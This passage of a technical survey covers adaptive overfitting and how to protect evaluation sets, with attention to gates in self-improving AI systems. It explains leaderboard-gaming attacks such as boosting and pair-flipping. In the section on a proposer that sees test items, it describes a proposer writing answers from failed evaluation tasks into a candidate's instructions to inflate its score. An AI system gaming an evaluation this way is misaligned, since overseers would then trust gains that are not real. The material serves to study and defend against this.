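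Rounding the scores offers little protection. Blum and Hardt proved that with k submissions on a test set of n items, their attack gains on the order of √(k/n), with probability 2/3, whenever the reported scores are within 1/√n of the exact ones. For 1,000 items, that allows errors of 3.2 percentage points. Kaggle rounded scores to 0.00001 at the time, which is well within that limit.

This can happen without anyone intending an attack. A developer who tries a hundred small edits separately, keeps those that seemed to help, and merges them into one version is following much the same procedure.

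### Publishing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy starts from a modest goal. Earlier results had shown that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen submissions. A leaderboard, however, only needs to show the best result so far. Let V(f) be the population score of submission f, and let Rₜ be the score on display after round t. The leaderboard error is the largest discrepancy at any time during the competition:

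leaderboard error = max over t ≤ k of | max over i ≤ t of V(fᵢ) − Rₜ |

(Blum and Hardt work with losses, where lower is better, so their inner maximum is a minimum.)

The Ladder keeps this error small by rarely changing what it displays. The organiser chooses a step η and, for each submission, does the following:

1. Compute the submission's score on the evaluation set.
2. If it exceeds the displayed score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it.
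3. Otherwise, display the old score again.

Suppose the step is 2 points and the displayed score is 70 percent. If a submission scores 71.6, the display stays at 70, and the participant learns only that the submission did not improve on the displayed score by the required 2 points. If a submission scores 72.7, the display changes to 72.

For any strategy the participants might follow, Blum and Hardt proved that at each round t

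P( |best V so far − Rₜ| > ε + η ) ≤ exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · log(4t/η) + 1 )

With a suitable step size, the leaderboard error after k submissions on a test set of n examples is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) with high probability. This error depends on k only through its logarithm, even though each submission may depend on all the earlier answers.

The proof bounds the number of ways the competition could unfold. For a fixed participant strategy, each new submission depends on the evaluation set only through the displayed scores, so the history of displayed scores determines every submission. The display changes only in jumps of at least η, and scores lie between 0 and 1, so there are at most about 1/η jumps. Each jump is specified by its round, one of k, and its new value, one of about 1/η. The number of possible histories is therefore at most roughly (k/η)^(1/η).

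Every submission that could arise in any of these histories is fixed before anyone draws the test items. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound therefore apply to the whole collection, and give an error of order

ε ≈ √( log(k/η) / (ηn) )

A larger step η reduces the number of possible histories, which makes ε smaller, but it also makes the displayed scores coarser. The two errors balance when η equals ε, which gives η³ ≈ log(k/η)/n and hence the cube root in the guarantee.

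The cube root makes the guarantee weak for test sets of ordinary size. With 4,000 items, 1,000 submissions and 95 percent confidence, the best step size is about 7 points, and the counting argument only ensures that the displayed score is within about 22 points of the true one. Under the same conditions, the three-step attack would inflate the score on an ordinary leaderboard by about 16 points, less than the Ladder's bound. With 4,000 submissions, the attack would inflate it by about 29 points, more than the Ladder's bound of 23. With a million items and 1,000 submissions, the bound falls to about 3.5 points.

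With k submissions and n test items, no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if the submissions are fixed in advance. If one submission is better than the rest by less than this, n items are too few to identify it reliably. Blum and Hardt left open whether the Ladder's cube-root error bound could be improved to match this square-root rate.

### A step that adjusts itself

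A fixed step is hard to choose before a competition, so Blum and Hardt also gave a version without parameters. It stores the best submission's result on each item and compares every new submission with those results. If s is the standard deviation of the per-item differences and n is the number of items, the new submission must lead by more than s/√n, which is one standard error. This is a paired t-test at a significance level of roughly 0.15. The step shrinks when two submissions agree on most items, as leading entries in a competition often do.

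In the earlier example, where an edit changes the outcomes of ten out of 100 tasks, the standard error is about 3.2 tasks, so the edit must win at least seven of the ten to pass. A worthless edit passes with probability 0.17, compared with 0.38 under the greedy gate. The rule also rejects more good edits. An edit that wins each changed task with probability 0.6, for a true gain of 2 points, passes with probability 0.38 instead of 0.63.

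Blum and Hardt call their use of the test primarily heuristic. A t-test assumes that the submission is independent of the data, but adaptive participants' submissions depend on it. The method also applies the test many times without correcting for the repetition. The theorem above covers only the version with a fixed step size.

They simulated the boosting attack against the parameter-free version with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. They adapted the attack to the Ladder by including in the majority vote only lists that had improved on the best score. Results were averaged over five repetitions. The ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the accuracy of the final list, which stayed near 50 percent on the other 8,000 items. The Ladder's score was off by no more than the score of the luckiest of k random lists would be by chance. By the normal approximations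 above, after 1,000 submissions the ordinary leaderboard would show about 61 percent and the Ladder about 52.5 percent.

The Ladder withstands this attack because its threshold rises while the evaluation set stays fixed. Only on the order of log k of k random lists set new records, so the majority vote has little information to combine.

Small changes to the leading entry are a more serious threat to the parameter-free version, and the simulation did not include them. A participant could start from a random list of labels and flip two at a time. If both were wrong, the score rises by two items, while the standard error is only √2 items, so the change passes. This happens for a quarter of the pairs. Going once through 1,000 items takes 500 submissions and raises the displayed score from about 50 percent to about 75 percent, with no true gain. A fixed step of a few points would block all of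 these changes. The weakness matters for self-improving systems because their candidates are usually small edits of the incumbent.

### The Ladder on real submissions

A rule that withholds information could also spoil an honest competition. To check this, Blum and Hardt replayed a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. The contest had 200 teams and used 3,600 test items for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one. They ran the parameter-free Ladder on the 1,785 submissions they could process and recomputed both rankings.

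The rankings changed little. In the private top ten, the entries in sixth and eighth place swapped positions, and on the public leaderboard only places five to seven changed. Differences this small are well within the noise of the data. Blum and Hardt compared the top public submission with each of the next nine on the private items, and only those ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from it after a Bonferroni correction.

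The replay is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary competition. It provides almost no evidence about whether the Ladder prevents overfitting, because there was hardly any to prevent. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones. How much entrants overfit across many Kaggle competitions is a separate empirical question. Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason the problem may often be mild is that analysts who use the test set only to check whether their latest attempt is well above their previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.

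### From a leaderboard to a gate

The Ladder's guarantee applies to the best score displayed. If a submission does not beat the previous best by the required step, the participant gets no estimate of how good it is, and the leaderboard error does not count the missing estimate as a mistake. A real improvement smaller than the step can therefore go unnoticed.

This is a nuisance for competitors, but they can keep the improved version and build on it. Three real gains of 1 point each will together clear a step of 2 points. A self-improving system that discards every rejected candidate cannot accumulate gains this way, so too large a step can stall it, as with threshold selection. To use the Ladder as a gate, a system would need some way to reuse rejected edits, such as testing several of them together. Choosing which edits to combine by their individual scores would make the boosting attack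 possible again, so the gate would have to hide those scores.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that each accepted change is an improvement. If the step η is smaller than the error in comparing two scores, a candidate can exceed it by chance and replace a better incumbent. The fixed step limits how often this can happen, because the displayed score can rise at most about 1/η times per run. A gate can also reveal less than the original Ladder does. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a gate that returns a single bit, indicating whether the candidate beat the best so far.

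### Correcting the winner's score afterwards

Another approach leaves the search unchanged and corrects the final reported score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of a leader's score is due to selection. They draw m tasks at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's N tasks and rerank all the systems on this sample. The new winner usually scores higher on the sample than on the full benchmark. They average this excess over thousands of samples, multiply it by √(m/N) to adjust for the smaller number of tasks, and subtract it from the leader's score.

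Drawing fewer than N tasks matters when systems are nearly tied. The observed gaps between such systems are largely due to chance, but a ranking from a full-sized sample would reflect them as if they were real differences. In a smaller sample, noise outweighs these gaps, so the order of nearly tied systems becomes arbitrary, as it should be.

The correction can be larger than the gains on a leaderboard. In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for the lead at 79.2 percent. The correction lowers both to 78.3. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Over 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues also picked winners on half of each benchmark and scored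 them again on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. But they assume a fixed pool of entries and warn that adaptive submissions can add further bias.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, address systems that have gone through a search, such as automatic tuning of prompts. Their method, SIREN, begins when the search is over. It freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of tasks that the search did not use. It then splits the pool at random into two halves, ten times over. In each split, the scores sₖ on one half determine a weight for every candidate,

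weight of candidate k = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

and the other half supplies the scores that go into the weighted average. The final estimate is the mean over the ten splits. To obtain confidence intervals, SIREN randomly reweights the tasks, which is much cheaper than repeating the search.

The weights replace a hard choice of the best candidate because a few tasks can change that choice when candidates are nearly tied. In a simulation with two candidates of similar quality, nominal 95 percent intervals based on the hard choice contained the true value as little as 89.8 percent of the time. With the weights, they did so between 93.7 and 96.0 percent of the time.

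Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with eleven open-weight language models, two tuning methods and four budgets on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They compared each reported score with the same reference, the average result of the weighted rule over 100,000 random splits. In the four combinations of subject and tuning method, the best candidate's score on the whole pool averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above this reference. SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08.

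Most of that contrast comes from setting τ to 1 in the experiments, not from the winner's curse. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, this setting makes the weights almost equal. In a shortlist of ten where one candidate scores 35 percent and the others 30, the leader gets a weight of only 10.5 percent. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a good candidate should exceed it. Zhang and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, which measures each method against the fresh-data performance of the rule it describes. The average absolute error was 0.22 points for the naive best score and 0.24 for SIREN, and in 165 of 176 cases both correctly indicated whether tuning had helped.

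The naive score's small error fits the theory for candidates fixed in advance. The shortlists had six or ten candidates, and the pools had more than 1,000 questions that were not used in the search. SIREN's guarantees also require a frozen shortlist and separate tasks. A loop that keeps writing new candidates in response to scores on a single evaluation set meets neither condition, and Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

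## The reusable holdout and differential privacy

The Ladder protects a leaderboard by reporting only clear improvements. A developer often wants to know more, such as whether a particular component helps, and uses the answer to choose the next experiment. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces a way to answer many such questions from one holdout set, which is data kept aside to check results. In a self-improving system, the holdout is the evaluation set, and the training set consists of tasks that the proposer may study freely.

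### An accurate classifier for random labels

To show why an ordinary holdout fails, they built a data set with nothing to find. Each example had 10,000 attributes, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a label of +1 or −1, chosen at random. On new data, no classifier can be right more than half the time. They put 10,000 examples in the training set and another 10,000 in the holdout. A simulated analyst then built a classifier in a common way:

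1. Compute each attribute's correlation with the label on both sets.
2. Keep the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation for a correlation that arises by chance.
3. Of these, select the k attributes with the largest training correlations.
4. For each example, add up the selected attributes, each with the sign of its correlation, and predict the sign of the sum.

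Over 100 repetitions with k = 500, the classifier scored an average of more than 63 percent on both the training set and the holdout. This happened even though step 2 confirms every attribute on separate data, which looks like good practice.

A short calculation reproduces this figure. An attribute passes step 2 by luck with probability 0.317 × 0.159 ≈ 0.05, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass. Their holdout correlations average about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.0153, because step 2 removed the smaller ones. On a holdout example, the sum of 500 such attributes has a mean of 500 × 0.0153 ≈ 7.6 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of √500 ≈ 22.4, so it has the right sign with probability Φ(7.6/22.4) ≈ 0.63. As in the boosting attack on leaderboards, many small chance advantages add up. If the analyst had used the holdout only for the final score, that score would have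 been about 50 percent.

In a companion experiment, Dwork and colleagues shifted 20 of the attributes by 0.06 in the direction of the label, which made them predictive. By the same kind of calculation, a classifier that uses only those 20 is right about 61 percent of the time. With 500 attributes, the added noise lowers true accuracy to about 52 percent, but the ordinary holdout would show about 65 percent. An analyst who chose the number of attributes by the holdout score would therefore pick the worse classifier.

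### Thresholdout

The analyst can access the holdout only through their algorithm, Thresholdout. A query is any function that assigns each example a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants its average over the population. A candidate's score on each example is such a query. The algorithm has a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. It draws its noise from Laplace distributions, which are symmetric around zero and fall off exponentially. Lap(b) denotes the one whose draws have an average absolute value of b.

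1. Draw γ from Lap(2σ) and set the working threshold to T + γ.
2. For each query, stop answering if the budget is used up. Otherwise, compute the query's average on the training set and on the holdout, and draw η from Lap(4σ).
3. If the two averages differ by no more than T + γ + η, return the training average.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout average plus fresh noise from Lap(σ), reduce the budget by one, and draw a new γ.

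Suppose T is 4 points, σ is 0.5 points and the budget is 20. The algorithm draws γ = 0.3, so the working threshold is 4.3. A candidate scores 71 percent on the training set and 66 percent on the holdout. With η = −0.8, the limit for this query is 3.5 points. The 5-point gap exceeds the limit, so the algorithm draws new noise, say 0.4, returns 66.4 percent, and lowers the budget to 19. If the candidate had scored 69 percent on the holdout, the 2-point gap would have been within the limit, and the algorithm would have returned the training score of 71 percent without revealing the holdout score to the analyst.

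Because the comparison is noisy, an analyst cannot find the exact holdout average by submitting slight variations of a query and seeing where the answer switches.

In the experiment with random labels, an attribute's correlations with the label on the training set and on the holdout typically differ by about 0.014, well below the threshold of 0.04 that Dwork and colleagues used. Thresholdout therefore returned the training correlation for nearly all attributes, and the analyst learned almost nothing about the holdout. The selected attributes correlated with the label only by chance in the training set. By the calculation above, a classifier built from 500 of them would score about 70 percent on the training set but only 50 percent on the holdout, a gap large enough to make Thresholdout report a value near 50. With few attributes, the gap can stay below 4 points, and the reported accuracy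 can then be too high by that much. When some attributes were truly correlated with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

### A limit on the influence of one example

The guarantee behind Thresholdout comes from research on privacy. Suppose a hospital publishes statistics about its patients. Differential privacy requires that the published results would have been almost as likely if any one patient's record had been different. Formally, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two data sets S and S′ that differ in one element and every set O of possible outputs,

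P(M(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(S′) ∈ O) + δ

The case δ = 0 is called pure differential privacy. In this case, with ε = 0.1, replacing one example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5 percent.

Adding Laplace noise to an average makes it differentially private. Replacing one of n examples changes an average of numbers between 0 and 1 by at most 1/n. The density of Lap(σ) at x is proportional to exp(−|x|/σ), so a shift of 1/n changes it by a factor of at most exp(1/(σn)). One noisy answer is therefore private with ε = 1/(σn). For 1,000 examples and noise of 1 percentage point (σ = 0.01), ε is 0.1.

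Privacy limits overfitting because a candidate can fit the noise of a data set only by depending on the examples in it. Let φ be the candidate that a private analysis produces, and φ(xᵢ) its result on example xᵢ. Replace xᵢ with a fresh example, run the analysis again, and call the resulting candidate φ′. With pure privacy,

E[φ(xᵢ)] ≤ e^ε · E[φ′(xᵢ)]

The second analysis never used xᵢ, so xᵢ is a fresh test for φ′. The expectation on the right is therefore the expected population score. Averaging over all examples shows that the candidate's expected score on the data is at most e^ε times its expected population score. For ε = 0.05, the expected optimism is at most about 5 points.

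This bounds only the average. Dwork and colleagues also give a bound on the probability of a large error for pure privacy:

P( |score on the data − population score| ≥ ε ) ≤ 6 · exp(−ε²n)

For a candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 2 · exp(−2ε²n), so adaptivity loosens the bound only slightly as long as the whole analysis is differentially private.

### Many answers from the same data

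Older theory linked stability to generalisation. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) states that "stable algorithms cannot overfit." But the older notions of stability can fail when an analyst runs several stable algorithms in turn and lets each depend on the results of the last. Differential privacy has two properties that prevent this.

Any computation on a differentially private output is itself private. So if a proposer can access the holdout only through differentially private answers, its candidates are private with respect to that holdout, however it uses them.

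The other is composition. If m steps are each ε-private, the whole sequence is mε-private, even if each step depends on earlier answers. A sharper theorem allows a small δ′ and gives a total of

√(2m · ln(1/δ′)) · ε + mε(e^ε − 1)

If each of 10,000 answers has ε = 0.001, adding the privacy losses gives a total of 10, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The advanced composition theorem gives 0.54 with δ′ = 10⁻⁶. Its bound grows mainly with √m, where m is the number of answers, because the small losses partly cancel, as random errors do.

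This square root determines how many queries a data set can support. Suppose a mechanism adds noise of size τ to each of k answers, where τ is also the largest error the analyst will tolerate. Each answer costs 1/(τn) in privacy, and all k together cost about √k/(τn), ignoring logarithms. To keep the overfitting below τ, this total must be at most about τ, which gives

n ≈ √k / τ²

Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) proved this rate in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*. An earlier proof by Dwork's group needed √k/τ^2.5 samples, ten times as many when the tolerance τ is 1 percentage point.

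Their proof considers many copies of the mechanism running on independent data sets, and a monitor with access to the true distribution. From all the copies, the monitor picks the query that overfits its data set most. If a single copy overfitted with probability β, about 1/β copies would probably include at least one bad query, and the monitor would pick one. But the monitor only processes private outputs, so it is private too, and an argument like the one above shows that its chosen query cannot overfit much on average, so β must be small. Because the monitor searches all the queries in each run, the proof needs no separate correction for their number.

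### Limiting information instead of influence

Dwork and colleagues also gave a guarantee that does not need noise and that generalizes the counting argument behind the Ladder. If everything the analyst has learned so far fits into b bits, and each possible value of those bits would lead to a misleading result with probability at most β, then the overall probability of a misleading result is at most 2^b · β.

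Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, applies it to any yes-or-no test of the holdout, such as "Does the training score exceed the holdout score by more than 5 points?" It allows up to m tests and stops after B "yes" answers. There are at most about m^B possible sequences of answers, so a few "yes" answers among many tests reveal little about the holdout.

Short descriptions and differential privacy protect in different ways. An algorithm that publishes one bit of one patient's record has a very short output but is not private. A long list of noisy averages can be private. To combine the two, Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information, which measures how far an output can change the probability of any particular data set. The max-information between a data set S and an output Y is the smallest b for which

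P(S = s | Y = y) ≤ 2^b · P(S = s) for all s and y

If the max-information between the test set and the analyst's output is at most b bits, an event that has probability at most β for every fixed output has probability at most 2^b · β for the output the analyst actually receives. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most e^−50 that a fixed candidate's score is 5 percentage points too high. Max-information of 36 bits raises that bound to about e^−25. With 1,000 examples, the bound for a fixed candidate is e^−5, and max-information of only 3.6 bits raises it to about 8 percent.

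For any ε-private algorithm, max-information is at most 1.44 · εn bits. A relaxed version, which ignores outcomes of very small total probability, gives a sharper bound for independent examples. For 10,000 examples and an error tolerance of 5 percentage points, the first bound requires ε = 0.0025, while the relaxed version allows ε = 0.05. Max-information adds up over successive steps, so an analysis can mix private steps with steps that have short outputs.

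### How many queries n examples support

For a fixed accuracy, and ignoring logarithms, the main results are:

| Method | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| Exact averages, all queries fixed in advance | exponential in n |
| Exact averages, adaptive queries | about n |
| Averages with added noise, adaptive queries | about n² |
| Slow private methods, adaptive queries | exponential in n |
| Thresholdout | exponential in n, if at most about n² queries overfit the training set |

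The slow methods take time proportional to the number of possible data points. For examples with 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^100 possible points, so the methods are only of theoretical interest.

Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer slightly more than n³ adaptive queries from a sample of n points, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit to the order of n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. This matches what adding noise achieves, apart from logarithmic factors.

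Both proofs construct an analyst who uses the answers to work out which examples are in the method's sample. They use fingerprinting codes, a technique developed to protect films against piracy. A distributor hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, so that even a copy assembled from several customers' versions can be traced to at least one of them. In the proofs, the examples correspond to the customers, and answers computed from the sample reveal its members. In Hardt and Ullman's attack, a round of about n² queries identifies one example, and the next round leaves that example out. After about n rounds, the analyst knows almost the whole sample and can ask a query on which it is badly unrepresentative. Steinke and Ullman reduce the total from about n³ queries to about n² by using a code that adapts to earlier answers and identifies all the members.

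The analyst encrypts the queries so that an efficient method can read their values only on the examples in its sample. Without encryption, the method could evaluate a query on points outside its sample and so learn about the population from the query itself.

This analyst is much more hostile than a typical developer. It already knows the true distribution and asks queries only to make the method fail. The results also require data with enough attributes that the number of possible examples grows faster than any power of n. (With about n² attributes, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing time.) The results rule out a fast method that works for every analyst, but a proposer that is trying to improve a system may do far less damage. They also matter little for short runs, because with 1,000 tasks n² is a million queries, while a self-improving system may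 test only a few hundred candidates.

### The size of a guaranteed gate

Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, mentions a use close to self-improvement, in which a company repeatedly tests changes to a system on a benchmark before deploying them. For this use, the constants matter more than the growth rates.

The main theorem on Thresholdout covers m queries, a tolerance τ and a failure probability β. It sets T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 · ln(4m/β)). With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is then within τ of the population value until the budget runs out. Substituting these settings into the simpler of the theorem's two conditions on the holdout size gives

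n ≥ 1536 · B · ln(4m/β) / τ²

For 200 candidates, a tolerance of 5 points and 95 percent confidence, the requirements compare as follows:

| Approach | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| One set, all candidates fixed in advance | 1,800 |
| A new set for every candidate | 360,000 in total |
| Thresholdout with a budget of 1 | 5.9 million |
| Thresholdout with a budget of 20 | 119 million |

The first two rows use Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. In this example, collecting new tasks for every candidate takes about a sixteenth as many tasks as Thresholdout's guarantee requires with the smallest possible budget. The number of tasks required by the theorem's other condition grows only with √B, but its constant is so large that this condition requires fewer tasks only for budgets above about 22,000. A run of 200 rounds therefore doesn't benefit from the quadratic rate.

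These figures come from a proof written for simplicity rather than tight constants, and the true requirement may be far smaller. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout worked with 10,000 holdout examples, while the formula would require more than seven million at a comparable threshold. However, the theorem did not guarantee that result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues say in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview of this research, that the parameters were below what the proof needs. They also used Gaussian noise, for which their theorem does not hold.

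Thresholdout's proof guarantees very little for a test set of the usual size. With 1,000 tasks and σ = 1 point, the privacy parameter is 0.2 per unit of budget, so even with a budget of one, the proof guarantees only that scores are within 20 points of the truth.

*Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) gives guarantees for data that arrive during the analysis, as when a developer adds tasks during a run. Its bound outperformed baselines built from results for fixed data sets. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate that avoids adaptive overfitting by freezing each candidate before collecting a fresh audit sample. The gate uses a union bound to divide the allowed error among candidates and metrics. Its guarantee does not cover unrestricted reuse of a fixed sample. By the comparison above, this approach can take fewer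 resources where new tasks are easy to obtain.

### Small edits and the budget

Thresholdout's tolerance applies to single scores, so a measured gain, which is the difference between two scores, can be off by twice the tolerance. With a threshold of 4 points, if a candidate gains 3 points on the training set and nothing on the holdout, Thresholdout usually returns its training score, and a greedy gate accepts the candidate.

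Several such acceptances push the incumbent's training score more than 4 points above its holdout score. Thresholdout then returns holdout scores, which limits the total optimism. But a small edit inherits most of its parent's gap, so almost every later candidate also exceeds the threshold and uses up budget. A budget of 20 could run out about 20 rounds later, even if none of those edits overfits further.

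The gate could instead query the per-task difference between candidate and incumbent, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The inherited gap then cancels, so the budget lasts longer. However, each false gain of 3 points now stays below the threshold on its own, and such gains can accumulate over rounds without triggering a check.

Nakkiran and Błasiok raise a related objection in *The Generic Holdout*. Thresholdout releases information whenever a hypothesis overfits the training data, so an analyst who proposes many bad hypotheses soon exhausts the holdout. Their alternative returns only "true" or "false" for each hypothesis. Every answer before the first "true" is "false", so the analyst could in principle have written down the whole sequence of hypotheses in advance by assuming that each one would fail. The ordinary union bound then applies, so the holdout can reject exponentially many false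 hypotheses.

This suits a scientist who stops after a few discoveries. A self-improving system continues after each acceptance, and every acceptance adds to the number of histories that the union bound must cover. The test also has to be strict, because a greedy gate that passes more than a third of worthless edits soon produces a long and varied history, even if it reveals only its decisions.

### A proposer that sees the test items

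All the privacy guarantees above require that the proposer have no access to the holdout except through the private mechanism. Dwork and colleagues explain that this condition is necessary for privacy to extend to everything an analyst does with the answers. Many self-improving systems break this condition by showing the proposer the tasks that the incumbent failed, often with the correct answers or a log of the attempt.

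A proposer that sees ten failed tasks from a set of 100 can write their answers into the system's instructions. The candidate then gains 10 points on the evaluation set and perhaps nothing on the population. Adding noise to the reported score cannot prevent this, because the proposer got its information from the tasks themselves rather than from the score. The candidate now depends heavily on individual tasks, which differential privacy rules out. Thresholdout would not detect the problem either if the same answers also raised the score on the training tasks.

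The proposer cannot copy answers from the test if all examples of failure come from a separate pool, as in Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs, and the proposer has no access to the text, answers or logs of the evaluation tasks. Even then, a gate that reports exact comparisons is not differentially private.

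## Years of reuse on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, and Kaggle

By the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers had spent years developing image classifiers by trying an idea, checking its score on a public test set and trying again. Most of them used the same few test sets, which is the kind of reuse the worst-case theory warns against. If this reuse had caused as much overfitting as a deliberate attack can, much of the decade's measured progress would not have been real. In 2019, several groups looked for this overfitting and found very little.

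### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. The new CIFAR-10 images came from the same larger collection as the old ones, and two of the researchers stood in for the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals and paid crowd workers to select those that showed a given class. The new test sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

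Classifiers from a decade of research all did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − old population score) + (old population score − new population score) + (new population score − new score)

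The first bracket is the optimism gap from reusing the old test set, the second is the effect of any change in the distribution of images, and the third is sampling error on the new set. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about 1 point either way, which is too small to explain the drop.

One model's drop cannot separate overfitting from a changed distribution, but a series of models can. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old set, so they should have overfitted more, and progress on the new images should have flattened. It did not. The scores lay close to straight lines:

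CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

On CIFAR-10, an improvement from 90 to 95 percent accuracy on the old images corresponded to an improvement from 79.4 to 87.9 percent on the new ones. The ranking of the models also barely changed.

A slope above 1 is less surprising than it looks, because a harder test set can produce it without any help from overfitting. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill. If the new images are harder by a constant amount c, then

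Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − c

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, one of the weaker models fell from 85.6 to 73.1 percent and the strongest from 98.4 to 95.5. Both drops correspond to c = 0.45, so a uniformly harder test set accounts for them without any overfitting that grew over the years. On ImageNet, c is about 0.31 for AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and 0.34 to 0.36 for its prominent successors. Under this model, growing overfitting could explain only about 1.5 points of the best classifier's drop.

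Recht and colleagues also showed how easily the distribution can change. They knew what share of crowd workers had selected each photograph, and they used it to draw three ImageNet test sets from the same pool:

| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only those with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
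| Those with the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, but average accuracy varied by 14 points among them, so a small difference in how people picked the images could produce the whole drop.

Recht and colleagues point out that if reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, neither the slope nor the ranking would reveal it. Testing for this would require a second test set that someone had split off at random from the first and kept hidden for years.

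### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle already had such hidden sets, since it usually splits a competition's test items at random between the public and private leaderboards. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They could study 34 of these in most detail because those used plain accuracy as the score.

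In 33 of the 34 Kaggle competitions, private scores rose along with public ones. Apart from five outliers, the average difference between the two was within about 2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive.

Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10 percent. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, which drew 24,532 submissions on 59,657 public items, the top submissions' public accuracy was about 1 point higher than their private accuracy. With as many submissions and public items, the three-step attack on yes-or-no labels would have added about 20 points to public accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound allow an error of 1.1 points even for candidates fixed in advance. A speech recognition contest had more than seven submissions for every public item, which would be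 enough for an attacker to test the items one by one if the labels were yes-or-no. Its top submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones.

A finer test did find traces of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues computed how often a random split of the items would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Large gaps were more common than chance would suggest, especially among the top submissions, and less so among each team's first attempts. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. However, the test assumes that each submission had its own random split, when they all shared one, and with 200,000 items it flags even tiny differences. Some mild overfitting probably occurred, but it typically amounted to less than 1 point.

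The five outliers had other explanations. The organisers of a robotics contest confirmed that the split was not properly random. Another contest had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. A third had a public set of 90 items, and the last two had private sets of 209 and 100. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test items as protection against adaptive overfitting.

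Many self-improving systems have evaluation sets as small as those in the outlier competitions, so they resemble the outliers more closely than they resemble the other competitions. The Kaggle data give little reassurance about sets of this size, though it is reasonable to set the outliers aside when asking whether large benchmarks can be trusted.

Overfitting has also occurred in individual Kaggle contests. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson in simulated data, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the drop to the team adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests, compares the agents with the private leaderboards because some human submissions had overfitted the public ones.

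### Similar models share their luck

There are several compatible explanations for why reuse did little damage. Blum and Hardt suggest that careful analysts behave like the Ladder. Another explanation is that successful strategies have short descriptions. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, add that the models researchers try tend to make the same mistakes.

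The similarity η of two models is the probability that both are right or both are wrong on a random item. It averaged 0.85 among 66 ImageNet classifiers, compared with the 0.62 expected if the models had made their errors independently.

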